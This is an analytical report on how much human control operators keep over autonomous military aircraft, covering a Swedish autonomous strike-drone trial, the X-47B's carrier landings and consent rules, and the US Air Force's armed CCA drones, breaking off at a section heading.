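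When the chosen vehicle disappeared from view, the drone flew to its last known position and searched for it again. Once the software had identified the vehicle with enough confidence, it steered the drone towards it, correcting the course 30 to 50 times a second. According to InternetUA, the drone ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable target and dropped an explosive on it. Strictly, the drone was therefore a small bomber and not a loitering munition, though one that dived into its target would choose the same target.

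The published accounts differ. Scaleout's three target types do not include an engineering vehicle, so the vehicle may have stood in for one of them. Scaleout calls the aircraft an Airolit S1, and InternetUA calls it BAE Systems' ALMA. Nordic Defence Sector's *How the industrial giants will scale up* describes ALMA as a concept for a cheap loitering munition that Bofors is developing with several start-ups, so both names could be right. Bofors' press release about the event did not mention the strike.

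The accounts of human supervision differ too. The headline of *Autonomous strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano* (Downing, 2026) claims "no human input and zero external comms", and Scaleout describes a mission with no operator in the loop and no network connection. InternetUA reports a continuous connection and a standby pilot who never had to intervene. Most likely the organisers kept a link for safety and the software did not use it. If so, the trial had a human on the loop but demonstrated software that could work with the human out of the loop.

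In TechRadar's *Resilience comes from designing for disconnection, not assuming more connectivity*, Scaleout's chief executive, Andreas Hellander, distinguishes between operating without a connection, which is a technical property, and operating without human authority, which he calls "a policy, legal and ethical decision". He says a drone that loses its link should follow a failsafe that people approved in advance, which may let it continue a limited task. In the Karlskoga trial, the limited task was to choose a target and bomb it.

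### How a drawn area differs from the Harpy's

A Harpy crew also draws an area, specifies a kind of target and leaves the software to find one. InternetUA compares the two to show that the Swedish drone was not the first machine to choose its own target. In some respects the Karlskoga crew had more control. Their drone flew five kilometres at about 20 metres a second, which takes just over four minutes, so the crew's information was recent. A Harpy may attack almost nine hours after launch. But a larger munition could carry the Swedish drone's computer for much longer.

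The greater difference is that the software can mistake civilian lorries for targets, whereas a radar seeker would not detect them because they do not transmit. Suppose an area contains five missile launchers and 500 civilian lorries, and the software correctly identifies 90 percent of the launchers and mistakes only 2 percent of the lorries for launchers. On average it will report 4.5 real launchers and ten lorries, so more than two-thirds of its reports will be wrong.

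The person who draws the map can reduce misidentifications more than the software can. If the crew draws a smaller area around a wood with the same five launchers and only 20 lorries, the expected number of misidentified lorries drops from ten to 0.4. The crew of a munition that recognises targets by camera therefore has to exclude everything that looks like a target from the area, whereas a Harpy crew mainly has to worry about what is near a target. The Karlskoga trial could not test this properly because it took place on a closed range, where the organisers controlled which vehicles were present.

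Image profiles also change more easily. Scaleout's system can retrain on what units have seen in the field and send the new model to every drone. Hellander says that a person labels the new pictures and an operator approves the model before it is sent, but Scaleout's article advertises updates "without manual intervention". An officer who has learned what the software tends to confuse may be wrong about it a month later because the model has changed. This unpredictability is one reason some analysts want to ban machine learning in targeting.

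A camera profile can include anything visible. The Harpy's seeker detects only transmitters, but engineers can train a network to recognise bulldozers or people as easily as launchers. The engineering vehicle in Sweden was armoured, but civilians use similar machines to dig foundations and clear roads. The propane tanks in Zaporizhzhia stood at a petrol station. An attack may be unlawful because of what engineers trained the software to find, even if the crew draws the area carefully and the software recognises its target perfectly.

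## The X-47B: automated flight under the direction of a ship's crew

The US Navy used the X-47B programme to find out whether a jet without a pilot could take off from an aircraft carrier and land on it again without getting in anyone's way. Its engineers automated almost all of the flying, but the ship's crew could refuse a landing until the last moments. The programme never attempted to automate target recognition, such as picking out a lorry by camera.

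Northrop Grumman built two X-47Bs, each slightly smaller than the Navy's F/A-18 fighter and weighing about 20 tonnes fully loaded. The work grew out of a project that DARPA (the Pentagon's research agency) and the Office of Naval Research began in 1999, according to the Office's *The X-47B Unmanned Combat Air Vehicle-Navy*. The 2007 contract was worth $635.8 million, and by January 2012 the estimated cost had reached $813 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *New drone has no pilot anywhere, so who's accountable?* (2012).

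### Commands without a stick

The mission operator used a keyboard and mouse, with a special hand controller for landings. Breaking Defense reported in May 2013 that the operator could tell the aircraft to land, wave off or fly to a given point. The onboard computer then worked out how to bank, climb and adjust the engine. In IEEE Spectrum's *X-47B Robot Aircraft Will Do It All With a Mouse Click*, a Northrop vice-president promised that one click would start the engine, another would make the aircraft taxi, and a few more would make it "take off and come home".

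A mouse was not enough for taxiing, the part of the mission in which a person steered the X-47B directly. On a carrier's deck, crew members in yellow shirts direct pilots with hand signals, which the aircraft could not read. A deck operator therefore watched the signals and steered it with a wireless controller worn on the wrist. The controller operated the wheel brakes, engine thrust and nosewheel steering, according to Air & Space magazine's *The X-47 Ships Out*. The Navy tested this method aboard the USS Harry S. Truman in December 2012, moving the aircraft slowly around the deck, the hangar and the lifts.

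The X-47B's designers had to turn the spoken orders and coloured lights used on a carrier into digital messages. Popular Science reported that they reduced an operations manual of more than 100 pages to 53 commands. The designers also put the aircraft, the mission operator, the control tower, the air traffic controllers and the officer who supervises landings on one digital network. The mission operator's equipment was in a ready room, where pilots normally wait for their flights, according to *Navy UCAS achieves milestone aboard Eisenhower*, a release from NAVAIR, the Navy's aviation command.

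Who could intervene depended partly on which functions the Navy chose to use. During the first landings in July 2013, the tower could not send the aircraft a digital wave-off. USNI News (2013) reported that it could by that November, although the programme manager said the software had always included this capability.

The designers also decided in advance what the X-47B would do if it lost its link to the crew. If the link failed during an approach, the aircraft would fly past the ship and circle round for another attempt. If the link never came back, it would look for somewhere to land ashore or, as a last resort, ditch in the sea, with no one able to redirect it if a fishing boat was in the way.

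### One landing, step by step

A carrier landing leaves little room for error because the landing area is short and the ship is moving. The aircraft has to catch one of several cables with a hook under its tail. The approach path slopes down at about 3.5 degrees, so an aircraft that is one foot too high touches down about 16 feet too far along the deck.

The X-47B found the deck by satellite navigation. Receivers on the ship and the aircraft each worked out a position, and the computer used the difference between them. This is more accurate for landing than either position alone, because a satellite error that shifts both positions three metres north doesn't change the difference. The ship also transmitted its speed and the motion of its deck.

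The landing signal officer, an experienced pilot who stands beside the landing area, supervised the approach. On 10 July 2013, aboard the USS George H.W. Bush, the officer was Lieutenant Commander James Reynolds, whose account appears in *Talking to No One* (Tucker, 2013). The table combines his description with the sequence in *No pilot, no problem* (Reinken and Stevens). The times at 200 feet are estimates that assume a deck 60 feet above the water.

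| Point in the approach | What the computer does | What people can do |
|---|---|---|
| About five miles out | Starts processing the ship's position and deck motion, more than 100 times a second | Order a wave-off or a new course |
| A little over a mile out | Flies down the approach path | The mission operator reports the approach, and the landing signal officer takes charge and presses a switch to consent |
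| 200 feet above the water, about 9 to 11 seconds before touchdown | Waves off if it has received no signal from the officer | Still order a wave-off, even after consent |
| The last 3.5 seconds | Continues to the deck, with its automatic wave-offs disabled | Only the landing signal officer can order a wave-off |
| Touchdown | Takes off again if the hook misses the cables | Send it round for another attempt |

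Reynolds called his signal "the digital consent for the aircraft to land". He gave it with the same handheld switch he used to control the signal lights for human pilots. He gave the aircraft no directions about its height or line.

The aircraft will not land until the officer consents, but after that the officer does not have to send anything more for the landing to continue. If the officer's own link failed in the last three and a half seconds, presumably nobody could stop the landing, because by then the software would be ignoring every reason to wave off except the officer's command.

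That interval is short but covers a fair distance. NAVAIR's *Unmanned X-47B makes historic landing aboard USS George H.W. Bush* gives the aircraft's speed as about 145 knots, or 74.6 metres a second:

**74.6 metres per second × 3.5 seconds = 261 metres**

This is somewhat less than the carrier's length. If 145 knots was the speed through the air, a 25-knot wind over the deck would reduce the closing speed to 120 knots, and the aircraft would be about 216 metres from touchdown when the interval began. It would be only 13 to 16 metres above the deck.

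A likely reason for disabling the automatic wave-offs is that a false alarm so close to the deck could be more dangerous than landing with a minor fault. The officer cannot use the full 3.5 seconds to decide because, as with an abort during a munition's dive, some of that time is needed to react and for the aircraft to climb away.

The designers could make refusal the default before 200 feet because an unnecessary wave-off wastes only some fuel and a few minutes. In an attack, the same rule might let a missile launcher escape, so a commander would have more reason to object to it.

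Reynolds thought that future automated aircraft would still need a landing signal officer, because computer code is fast but "doesn't adapt". One might expect a landing signal officer to think so, but the Navy's experience gives the view some support. When the Navy introduced a new system of landing lights in the 1950s, it tried to do without these officers, but the accident rate rose dramatically and it quickly brought them back.

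### What the trials of 2013 tested

The Navy tested the landing software on a crewed aircraft first. In July 2011 an F/A-18 carrying the X-47B's avionics and software made 36 approaches to the USS Eisenhower, including six landings in which it caught a cable. A pilot sat in the cockpit as a precaution but never touched the stick.

The X-47B began with touch-and-go landings, in which the wheels touch the deck and the aircraft takes off again without catching a cable. The Navy doesn't usually start this way with a new crewed aircraft. Captain Jaime Engdahl, the programme manager, told Breaking Defense that catching a cable was "a simple mechanical event", but the software that brought the aircraft to the deck was new.

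NAVAIR's *UCAS demo timeline* gives the record of the carrier trials that ended in July 2013:

| Event | Number |
|---|---|
| Approaches to the carrier | 16 |
| Planned tests of wave-off functions | 5 |
| Touch-and-go landings | 9 |
| Arrested landings, in which the hook caught a cable | 2 |
| Catapult launches | 3 |

The wave-off tests and the two kinds of landing add up to 16, so the total seems to leave out an approach on 10 July that ended in an unplanned diversion. The Navy ran many wave-off tests, which is a good sign because it was testing the means of stopping a landing as well as the landing itself.

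Sixteen approaches are too few to establish how reliable the aircraft was. Even if all of them had been independent and faultless, the failure rate could still have been as high as 17 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. The Navy also relied on more than 160 approaches and six arrested landings ashore, and on thousands of simulated ones. Simulations are useful for rehearsing known problems, but they can miss a fault that nobody thought to include.

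Both arrested landings took place on 10 July. A Northrop manager said afterwards that the aircraft had come within inches of its planned landing spots. It caught the third cable on the first landing and the second on the next, according to Defense Media Network's *Details of the X-47B’s First Autonomous Carrier Landing* (2013). Catching different cables is consistent with the manager's claim, since a hook can bounce over a cable.

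### Who diverted the aircraft on 10 July 2013

The third landing attempt that day failed when one of the X-47B's three navigation computers developed a fault about four miles from the ship. The aircraft landed instead at a NASA airfield on Wallops Island, Virginia. Accounts differ on whether the computer or a person was responsible.

Admiral Jonathan Greenert, the head of the Navy, gave the aircraft most of the credit. He was impressed that it had detected the problem and landed at another site, Defense Daily reported. *Drone Glitch Nixed Last Carrier Landing* (2013), a Military.com article, gives people a larger role, reporting that the aircraft "was told to abort" and that the human operator instructed it to fly to Wallops.

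The most detailed account, Nextgov's *Unmanned Aircraft Aborted Its Third Carrier Landing Attempt Following Computer Failure* (2013), draws on a briefing by Rear Admiral Mat Winter, who oversaw the programme. The three computers constantly checked one another. When two of them detected that the third had failed, the aircraft waved off automatically, pulled up and waited for instructions. The flight testers then decided against another attempt and sent it to Wallops, which was closer than its home base.

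The Aviationist (2013) gives the same order of events, and Engdahl's comments fit it. In *Navy*, a National Defense Magazine article (Sicard, 2013), he describes "pre-planned logic" that identified the fault and alerted the mission operator, who then chose to follow the test plan. He told reporters that the team had "decided that we had done enough for the day". So software most likely broke off the approach under a rule engineers had written, and people chose where the aircraft went next.

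They had time to choose, because the aircraft took about 100 seconds to cover four nautical miles at 145 knots, and once it had climbed away, they no longer had to decide before it reached the deck. If the fault had appeared three seconds before touchdown, the software would not have waved off, and Reynolds would have had to judge from what he could see.

The Aviationist also asked what would have happened if the drone had made the wrong decision. A false alarm at four miles would have meant flying another circuit. A fault the computers failed to detect could have sent a 20-tonne jet into a deck full of people, and the officer could have prevented this only if the error was visible in time.

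Five days later the other X-47B set out for the ship but turned back because of a minor problem with its test instruments. The carrier then returned to port, and the programme missed its stated goal of at least three arrested landings, as Flight International reported.

### Crewed jets and a tanker

In August 2014 the Navy tested whether the X-47B could share a carrier with crewed aircraft. On 17 August an F/A-18 took off from the USS Theodore Roosevelt and the X-47B followed. According to Wings Magazine, the drone landed after a touch-and-go, and a deck operator steered it out of the way so that the jet could land.

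The two aircraft kept to the 90-second interval the Navy wanted between launches and between landings. NAVAIR's *X-47B achieves new set of firsts aboard USS Theodore Roosevelt* credits the drone's automatic folding wings and a new retracting tailhook. The deck operator also deserves some credit, because the drone had to clear the landing area before the next pilot could land. Over eight days the X-47B made five catapult launches, four arrested landings and nine touch-and-go landings, and crews practised moving it around the deck at night.

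The X-47B's last test was refuelling in flight. On 22 April 2015 it approached a tanker over the Chesapeake Bay, pushed its fuel probe into a basket trailing behind the tanker, and took on more than 4,000 pounds (1.8 tonnes) of fuel. NAVAIR's *Fueled in flight* reports that the aircraft steered the probe into the basket autonomously, a task that is difficult for human pilots. As on the carrier, software controlled the movement after a person had given permission. According to SatNews (2015), the aircraft moved into position behind the tanker only "upon clearance from the tanker crew".

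### "Fully autonomous" or "human in the loop"

Engdahl told Breaking Defense in one answer that the operator "always has direct control" and that the aircraft "is always autonomous". The two claims are compatible because he used "control" to mean giving orders and "autonomous" to mean carrying them out without a pilot. Someone who hears only one of them will get a poor idea of the aircraft.

The usual labels fit better when applied to one task at a time. People were in the loop for landing, because the X-47B would not touch down without an officer's consent. They were on the loop during the approach, because the computer adjusted the flight path many times a second and a person could only stop the approach. When the navigation computer failed, software acted before anyone approved the wave-off. On deck, a person drove the aircraft by remote control.

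"Fully autonomous" is therefore a fair description of the flying but a poor one of the whole operation. "Human in the loop" covers the officer's consent, but readers could also take it to mean that someone was steering.

Popular Science's *What The X-47B Reveals About The Future Of Autonomous Flight* (2013) tried to calm fears of robot warplanes by calling the X-47B "autonomous, not intelligent". It added that the operators always knew exactly what the aircraft was doing and could always change it. This overstates their control, because the mission operator could not order a wave-off in the last three and a half seconds, and nobody could redirect the aircraft after a permanent loss of the link. Preset rules made its behaviour easier to predict, but the July diversion still surprised its operators because they did not know that a computer was about to fail.

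Northrop's programme manager, Carl Johnson, overstated the abilities of the X-47B, which never carried weapons. He told the Los Angeles Times that it would know what weapons it was carrying and whether a threat was nearby, and would "do its own math and decide what it should do next".

### What an unarmed aircraft can show about killing

The Navy never armed the X-47B, and said in 2012 that it had no plans to. Northrop gave the aircraft weapons bays because the Navy wanted it to fly like a future armed aircraft, and the programme's name included the word "combat" for the same reason.

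The trials covered flight, navigation, refuelling and deck handling, but not target selection or weapon release. They included no test targets, so the X-47B's record contains no data on the accuracy of target identification.

Landing on a ship is also a different kind of problem from finding an enemy. The carrier continuously transmitted its position to the X-47B, and its crew helped the aircraft land. The tanker exchanged messages with it too. An enemy missile launcher does not transmit its position to the aircraft, and its crew may have hidden it under a net beside a civilian lorry.

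The X-47B could not recognise hand signals from a yellow-shirted sailor standing in front of it. At the time, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology were still developing a sensor that might let an aircraft like it follow such signals, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Pilot Not Included*.

An earlier American demonstrator, the Boeing X-45A, gives better evidence about automated attack. TWZ's *The Alarming Case of the USAF's Mysteriously Missing Unmanned Combat Air Vehicles* describes a test in which two X-45As responded to a simulated air defence site. One changed course to attack and asked a ground operator for permission. The operator approved, and the aircraft carried out a simulated bombing. Because the site was virtual, no civilians could have been near it.

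The X-47B's record still matters for armed aircraft because a jet that can fly to a point on a map and return to its ship could bomb a building there if someone entered the coordinates, without software that recognises buildings. IEEE Spectrum compared autonomous weapon release to launching a cruise missile. That comparison fits a fixed target that a person has chosen, but an aircraft that picked its own target would be more like a reusable Harpy.

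Much of the concern at the time was about what the Navy might automate next. Peter Singer, who wrote a book on robotic warfare, told the Los Angeles Times that the military would have to prove it could automate simpler tasks, such as refuelling and reconnaissance, before sending autonomous drones on seek-and-destroy missions. On this view, the X-47B was an early step towards such missions. A 2013 UN report discussed similar aircraft in its warning about lethal robots.

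Duck of Minerva's *Robotic Planes* (2012), a post on an international relations blog, questioned whether an aircraft that flies itself is a robotic weapon if a person makes the targeting decisions. It noted that press coverage nevertheless treated progress in unarmed systems as the start of a slippery slope. Singer is right that an autonomous bomber must first be able to fly. But airliners also have autopilots, and letting an aircraft choose whom to bomb would have required the Navy to make a separate decision and solve a much harder recognition problem.

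### How the Navy talked about an armed successor

The Navy planned to follow the X-47B with an armed drone called UCLASS, short for Unmanned Carrier-Launched Airborne Surveillance and Strike. Officers who spoke publicly about armed carrier drones expected a person to make the important decisions but gave few details of how this would work.

Rear Admiral Mike Manazir gave the clearest description in December 2013, in comments that the blog SNAFU (2013) reproduced. He imagined UCLASS as a flying "truck" that would carry air-to-air missiles for crewed fighters and go into combat "with a decision-maker". This person might lead a flight of F-35C fighters or sit in an E-2D, a crewed radar aircraft. Manazir did not say whether the decision-maker would approve each target or only tell the drone to engage enemy aircraft in an area. The second decision would be much like that of a Harpy crew.

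Captain Mark Hubbard, who commanded the Navy's Pacific strike fighter wing, told Smithsonian magazine that there would "always need to be men in the loop" for critical decisions. He also imagined one pilot leading three, four or even eight drones, though he admitted this sounded outlandish. That arrangement would leave the pilot little time to check each target.

The US Air Force's long-term drone plan of 2009 forecast that people would move further from the decision, from "in the loop" to "on the loop". Under the plan, machines could be permitted to make lethal decisions only after political and military leaders had resolved the legal and ethical questions. This Air Force forecast does not show what the Navy intended for UCLASS.

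Congress mostly debated what kind of aircraft to buy. At a July 2014 hearing, published in the House Armed Services Committee's *Unmanned Carrier-Launched Airborne Surveillance and Strike (UCLASS) Requirements Assessment* (2015), subcommittee chairman Randy Forbes complained that the Navy was putting endurance ahead of the ability to survive and carry weapons. Robert Martinage, a former Navy official, argued that a reported requirement to fly for 14 hours without refuelling would make the drone less stealthy and leave less room for bombs. Another member pointed out that much of the process was classified, so the public record may omit plans for weapon control.

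The choice of aircraft would have affected human control, whether or not anyone discussed it. A drone that watched the sea around its carrier could probably keep a good link, so an operator could study a suspicious boat before approving an attack. A stealthy drone hundreds of miles inside defended airspace might lose its link to jamming, or have to limit transmissions that could reveal its position. Its crew would therefore have to choose the targets before take-off, accept that it might return without dropping its bombs, or let software select targets.

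The Navy never had to make that choice for UCLASS. *Navy Sounds Like It Now Wants The Air Combat Drone* (Newdick and Rogoway, 2026) recounts that the Navy shelved the requirements in the mid-2010s and bought a tanker, the MQ-25, instead. Manazir's "decision-maker" therefore never had a real missile to release, and the Navy never had to show in a test what that person would see before releasing one.

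## Combat aircraft after the X-47B: who releases the weapon

The Navy dropped its strike drone before it had to settle who would release the weapons. The US Air Force now faces that decision because two of its uncrewed jets, the YFQ-42A and the YFQ-44A, fired live air-to-air missiles in 2026. Officials promise that a person will decide on every shot, and in the best-documented test a person did. It is less clear how specific that decision must be, or what the aircraft would do if jamming cut its link to the person deciding.

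### From strike drone to tanker

The Navy first wanted UCLASS to be a stealthy aircraft that could get past enemy air defences and bomb targets behind them. In 2012 it relaxed the strike requirements in favour of surveillance, and officials were still arguing over the aircraft's main role when the Pentagon chose a tanker instead in February 2016. Between 20 and 30 percent of the Navy's Super Hornet fighters were refuelling other aircraft, and a drone could take over that work. A tanker was also a simpler way to start flying drones from carriers, and it let the Navy leave most strike work to a later version.

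Boeing won the contract in August 2018 with the MQ-25 Stingray. Its prototype first flew in 2019 and refueled a Super Hornet in June 2021, but the first of the Navy's developmental aircraft did not fly until April 2026. The Navy approved limited production a month later. In September it signed a $562 million contract that pays for three aircraft and part of the work on three more. Deliveries should begin in 2029, and the Navy expects flight tests to last until the end of that fiscal year.

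Navy operators control the MQ-25 from a mission control station made by Lockheed Martin. They have no targets to approve because the aircraft's job is to refuel other aircraft. They could still lose control of a large aircraft near a crowded deck, a danger the X-47B's operators also had to manage. In April 2024, images appeared of an MQ-25 model with anti-ship missiles under its wings. The model is weak evidence of a plan to arm the aircraft, but an armed MQ-25 would bring back the question of who releases the weapon, which the Navy put aside when it dropped UCLASS.

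### What the pilot orders and what the software does

The Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) are armed drones that would accompany crewed fighters, carrying extra missiles, jamming enemy radars or scouting ahead. General Atomics makes the YFQ-42A Vengeance and Anduril the YFQ-44A Fury. Breaking Defense's *In first, Air Force fires live shot off CCA wingman drone* (2026) reports that both were approved for production in June 2026 and that each costs roughly $28 million, about a third of the price of an F-35A fighter. Officials once spoke of buying 100 to 150 of these first models, according to TWZ. *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile* (Rogoway, 2026) reports that the goal is now at least 500 by 2032.

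A fighter pilot cannot fly a second jet by hand while flying the first, so the drone must accept orders for whole tasks. General Atomics and the Air Force practised this with the MQ-20 Avenger, an older jet drone that stands in for the new drones. On 21 October 2025, an F-22 pilot used a tablet to command an MQ-20 over a Nevada test range, according to Defense One's *The pilot of an F-22 just controlled a drone wingman in flight* (2025).

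General Atomics' *GA-ASI and USAF Demonstrate Manned-Unmanned Teaming With F-22 and MQ-20* describes a later flight in which the F-22 pilot used a data link to command the MQ-20 to manoeuvre, change its waypoints, fly a combat air patrol (a repeated circuit that guards an area) and engage airborne threats. The Aviationist's *F-22 Raptor Again Controls MQ-20 Avenger In New Autonomy Test* (2026) confirms that the engagements were simulated.

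When an aircraft is ordered to patrol, its software works out the turns, the speed and the distance to keep from other aircraft. The X-47B's mission operator similarly picked a task and let the computer fly it. But an order to engage can now end in a missile launch, so it matters a great deal which decisions that order leaves to the software.

Who releases the weapon may depend on the aircraft's software. The Air Force is validating a common architecture that would let it run the best available programs on any compliant aircraft, according to Army Recognition. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CCAs Start Carrying Inert Missiles, Live Fire Shots Expected Later This Year* names Shield AI as the developer of the YFQ-44A's operational software, with Collins Aerospace also writing software for the programme. Breaking Defense lists Anduril as a third competitor. This approach is sensible because the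 Air Force can drop a poor supplier without dropping the aircraft. However, two YFQ-44As running different software could divide an attack differently between pilot and computer, and a description of one in 2026 may be wrong about the same airframe in 2030.

### Carrying, releasing and choosing

The tests demonstrate different capabilities, although press reports describe many of them as steps towards a combat drone. An aircraft may carry a bomb without ever having dropped it, or fire a missile at a target that its software did not help choose.

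| Date | Aircraft | What happened | What it tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | MQ-20 | An F-22 pilot commanded it by tablet | Control in flight |
| December 2025 | MQ-28 (Australia) | It hit a target drone with an AIM-120 missile | Release and a real interception |
| February 2026 | YFQ-44A | It flew with an inert AIM-120 | Carriage |
| February 2026 (reported) | MQ-20 | An F-22 pilot ordered simulated engagements | Orders to attack, without a weapon |
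| July 2026 | YFQ-44A | It fired an AIM-120 at a digital target | Release on command |
| September 2026 (announced) | YFQ-44A | Anduril showed it with bombs and rocket pods | Fit |
| October 2026 | YFQ-44A | An F-22 pilot directed it in flight | Control in flight |
| November 2026 | YFQ-42A | It fired an AIM-120 at a digital target | Release from an internal bay |

The September announcement was of a fit check, which establishes that a weapon can be mounted on the aircraft with enough clearance. According to D'Urso (2026), in *Anduril’s YFQ-44A Fury Expands Its Weapons Options With Air-to-Ground Munitions*, Anduril's pictures showed guided bombs and rocket pods under the Fury's wings, in configurations the company called "notional". The pictures indicate how Anduril hopes to develop the aircraft, but they are not evidence that it can find a lorry, or that an operator could tell a military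 lorry from a civilian one through its sensors.

In the February flights, the YFQ-44A carried an unarmed AIM-120, a radar-guided missile that American fighters use against distant aircraft. DefenseScoop (2026) reports that the Air Force wanted to evaluate the drone's structure and aerodynamics with the missile attached. Engineers then checked the data link between aircraft and missile in simulation.

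The live shot followed in July. Mark Shushnar, an Anduril vice-president, told Breaking Defense that the aircraft took off from Edwards Air Force Base in California and that Anduril's Lattice software then took in a target track, a running record of an aircraft's position and movement. An operator then tasked the drone to engage that target, and it fired "as instructed". By the usual labels there was a human in the loop, because a person gave the order after the target had appeared in the system.

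Shushnar did not specify where the operator was. *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that an F-22 pilot first controlled a YFQ-44A in October, so the operator in July was probably on the ground. *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* (Stassis, 2026) reports that the pilot gave the drone high-level directives in the October test. The drone had also flown in formation with F-35s that July, but their pilots did not control it. The public record therefore includes a missile shot on an operator's order and, separately, a fighter pilot directing the drone, but not yet a fighter pilot ordering a CCA to fire a real missile, which is the arrangement the Air Force is buying.

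The July test used a simulated target. General Kenneth Wilsbach, the Air Force's chief of staff, said that the missile "was tracking the target", which presumably means that it steered towards a simulated position, because its radar had nothing to detect. *YFQ-44A CCA Fires AIM-120 AMRAAM for the First Time* (D'Urso, 2026) notes that the missile seems to have carried a live warhead, judging by its coloured bands. The test could show that the drone released the missile safely and passed it the right data, but not whether anyone had identified the target correctly, since the organisers had invented it.

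The YFQ-42A's shot in November was similar, except that the missile came out of an internal bay over the China Lake range (D'Urso, 2026, *YFQ-42 Vengeance Becomes First CCA to Fire AMRAAM from Internal Weapons Bay*). The bay hides the missile from enemy radar, so the aircraft can go closer to enemy defences while armed. Earlier in the year, one of the drones had crashed in the California desert, and the Air Force had grounded the type for a month.

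Two other countries have gone further than the United States by firing at physical targets. The Royal Australian Air Force used a Boeing MQ-28 Ghost Bat to hit a "fighter-class target drone" in December 2025, and Turkey's Kızılelma has also shot down an aerial target with a radar-guided missile. But an aircraft that the organisers send up over a test range, with nothing else nearby, is about the easiest kind of target to identify, so these hits are no more evidence of good target selection than the American shots are.

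Software reportedly did not choose the target in any of these firings. The closest American precedent is still the Boeing X-45A's simulated bombing in the early 2000s, when the aircraft proposed an attack and a ground operator approved it.

### One order or a standing permission

The US Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*, the official release on the July shot, states that the decision to release a weapon "remains exclusively with a human operator". It also quotes General Dale White, who oversees the Pentagon's most important weapons programmes, as saying the tests confirm that the drones can carry out "the weapon employment sequence autonomously within pilot-defined parameters".

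A person can choose the target while software releases the weapon. Suppose a pilot selects one enemy fighter on a tablet and orders a drone to attack it. The drone flies to a good firing position, opens its bay, passes data to the missile and releases it, all within limits the pilot set. This would be the air-to-air equivalent of a Harop operator marking a truck and leaving the dive to the computer.

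"Pilot-defined parameters" could also describe a much looser arrangement, in which the pilot draws a box on the map and orders the drone to attack any enemy fighter that enters it during the next ten minutes. The pilot has still made a decision and set limits, but software selects each target, as it does for a Harpy. An officer could defend this arrangement by arguing that the pilot decided to release the weapons when drawing the box. The natural reading of "exclusively with a human operator" rules out this looser arrangement, and Shushnar's account of July fits the narrower one. Still, White's phrase covers both, and Rear Admiral Manazir left the same ambiguity in 2013 when he spoke of sending UCLASS into combat "with a decision-maker".

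Even the narrow version leaves time for things to go wrong. Suppose the pilot orders the attack when the drone is 100 kilometres from the enemy fighter, and the drone needs to be within 40 kilometres to fire. If each aircraft flies towards the other at 250 metres a second, the gap closes by 500 metres a second:

**60,000 metres ÷ 500 metres per second = 120 seconds from order to release**

If the missile then averages 1,000 metres a second and the target keeps coming, the missile hits it 32 seconds later, about two and a half minutes after the order. These numbers are illustrative, but this kind of delay occurs whenever a pilot orders an attack before the drone is in range.

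The pilot can cancel the order during the first two minutes if the link works and the pilot is still paying attention to that drone. The tracking system may also swap the labels of two aircraft that pass close to each other, and the drone would then carry out a valid order against the wrong aircraft. A second request for consent just before release would catch some of these errors, but it would interrupt a pilot who may be dodging a missile.

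The phrase "decision to release" suggests that a person must consent at the moment of release, which is a stricter rule than accepting an order given two minutes earlier. Which of the two the Air Force means matters more in practice than whether the drone counts as "autonomous".

### How firm the promise is

The July release calls human oversight a "foundational principle" and states that "CCA will not autonomously employ weapons". This commitment is firmer, at least on paper, than an earlier one. When the drones began carrying inert missiles, officials emphasised that humans would keep the authority to release weapons "through the developmental testing process", in the words of Air & Space Forces Magazine. That could have left the Air Force free to change the rule once testing ended. The July wording has no such time limit.

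However, a promise made in a press release does not bind anyone for long. The same officials said in the earlier announcement that the drones would operate within the "established command structures and legal frameworks" that apply to all Air Force weapons. That assurance adds less protection than it seems to, because the Pentagon's general policy on autonomous weapons requires appropriate human judgement over the use of force, which need not mean approval of every target. If a future chief of staff dropped the promise, that policy would not automatically restore it. The Air Force's 2009 drone plan forecast that people would move from "in the loop" to "on the loop".

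The Air Force's budget proposal for fiscal year 2026 included kits of tablets, cables and related equipment to let F-22 pilots control the drones, according to TWZ. This is some evidence that a pilot will be involved, since the Air Force would have little reason to buy the kits if it meant to send the drones off alone. But we can infer little from it about how closely the pilot will be involved, because a tablet can transmit a standing permission as easily as an order to attack one aircraft.

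The promise that the aircraft will not fire without a human order would best be built into the aircraft itself. According to the Air Force's release, the simulated tests before the July shot ensured that the drone carried out operator commands precisely. But correct shots on command, however many, don't show that the drone will hold fire without a valid order. Engineers would have to test that separately, by presenting the software with a suitable target and sending no order, or by sending an order that was garbled, out of date or meant for another drone.

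Designers could also put a lock between the autonomy software and the weapon, so that the missile stays on the aircraft until a valid message arrives from an operator. The X-47B followed a comparable rule when landing and waved off if the officer had not consented by 200 feet. With a separate lock, the Air Force could replace the autonomy software without reconsidering who releases the weapon. The July release mentions no such lock. One may well exist, because crewed aircraft have long had safeguards against accidental release, but outsiders cannot check.

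The promise is firm and public, and the one documented shot is consistent with it, but nobody has publicly shown that the software enforces it.

### A pilot with eight drones

A pilot with sole authority to release weapons can still be too busy to use it well. Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior officer in the Air Force's acquisition office, told a conference in December 2026 that the Air Force could drown people in data once it has connected everything (Trevithick, 2026, *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones*).

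The Air Force has not made clear how many drones one person would manage. Trevithick notes that earlier proposals ranged from three to eight for each crewed fighter. If a pilot gives each drone ten seconds of attention, checking them all takes 30 seconds with three drones and 80 seconds with eight. At the closing speed in the earlier example, the enemy comes 15 kilometres nearer in that time with three drones and 40 kilometres nearer with eight. These figures exclude the time the pilot needs to fly the fighter.

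Cropsey's remedy is a simpler display. Systems would gather data from many sensors, try to interpret it, and present the person "responsible for making lethal decisions" with a choice that feels largely intuitive. He compared this to a phone, which is complex inside but easy to use.

An intuitive display would help with the workload and keep a person in charge of the shot. But the system that simplifies the picture also determines what is left out. If it has misidentified an airliner as a bomber, a clean display with one red symbol makes the mistake harder to notice. Holbrook's participants changed their minds so readily partly because they could no longer see the evidence, and a pilot with an intuitive display could be in the same position. A good design would let the pilot use one touch to call up the raw evidence, such as the track's history or whether the aircraft is transmitting as a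 civil flight. But Cropsey also wants decisions to move at "light speed" compared with everything around them, and a pilot under that pressure will seldom look at the evidence.

### When jamming cuts the link

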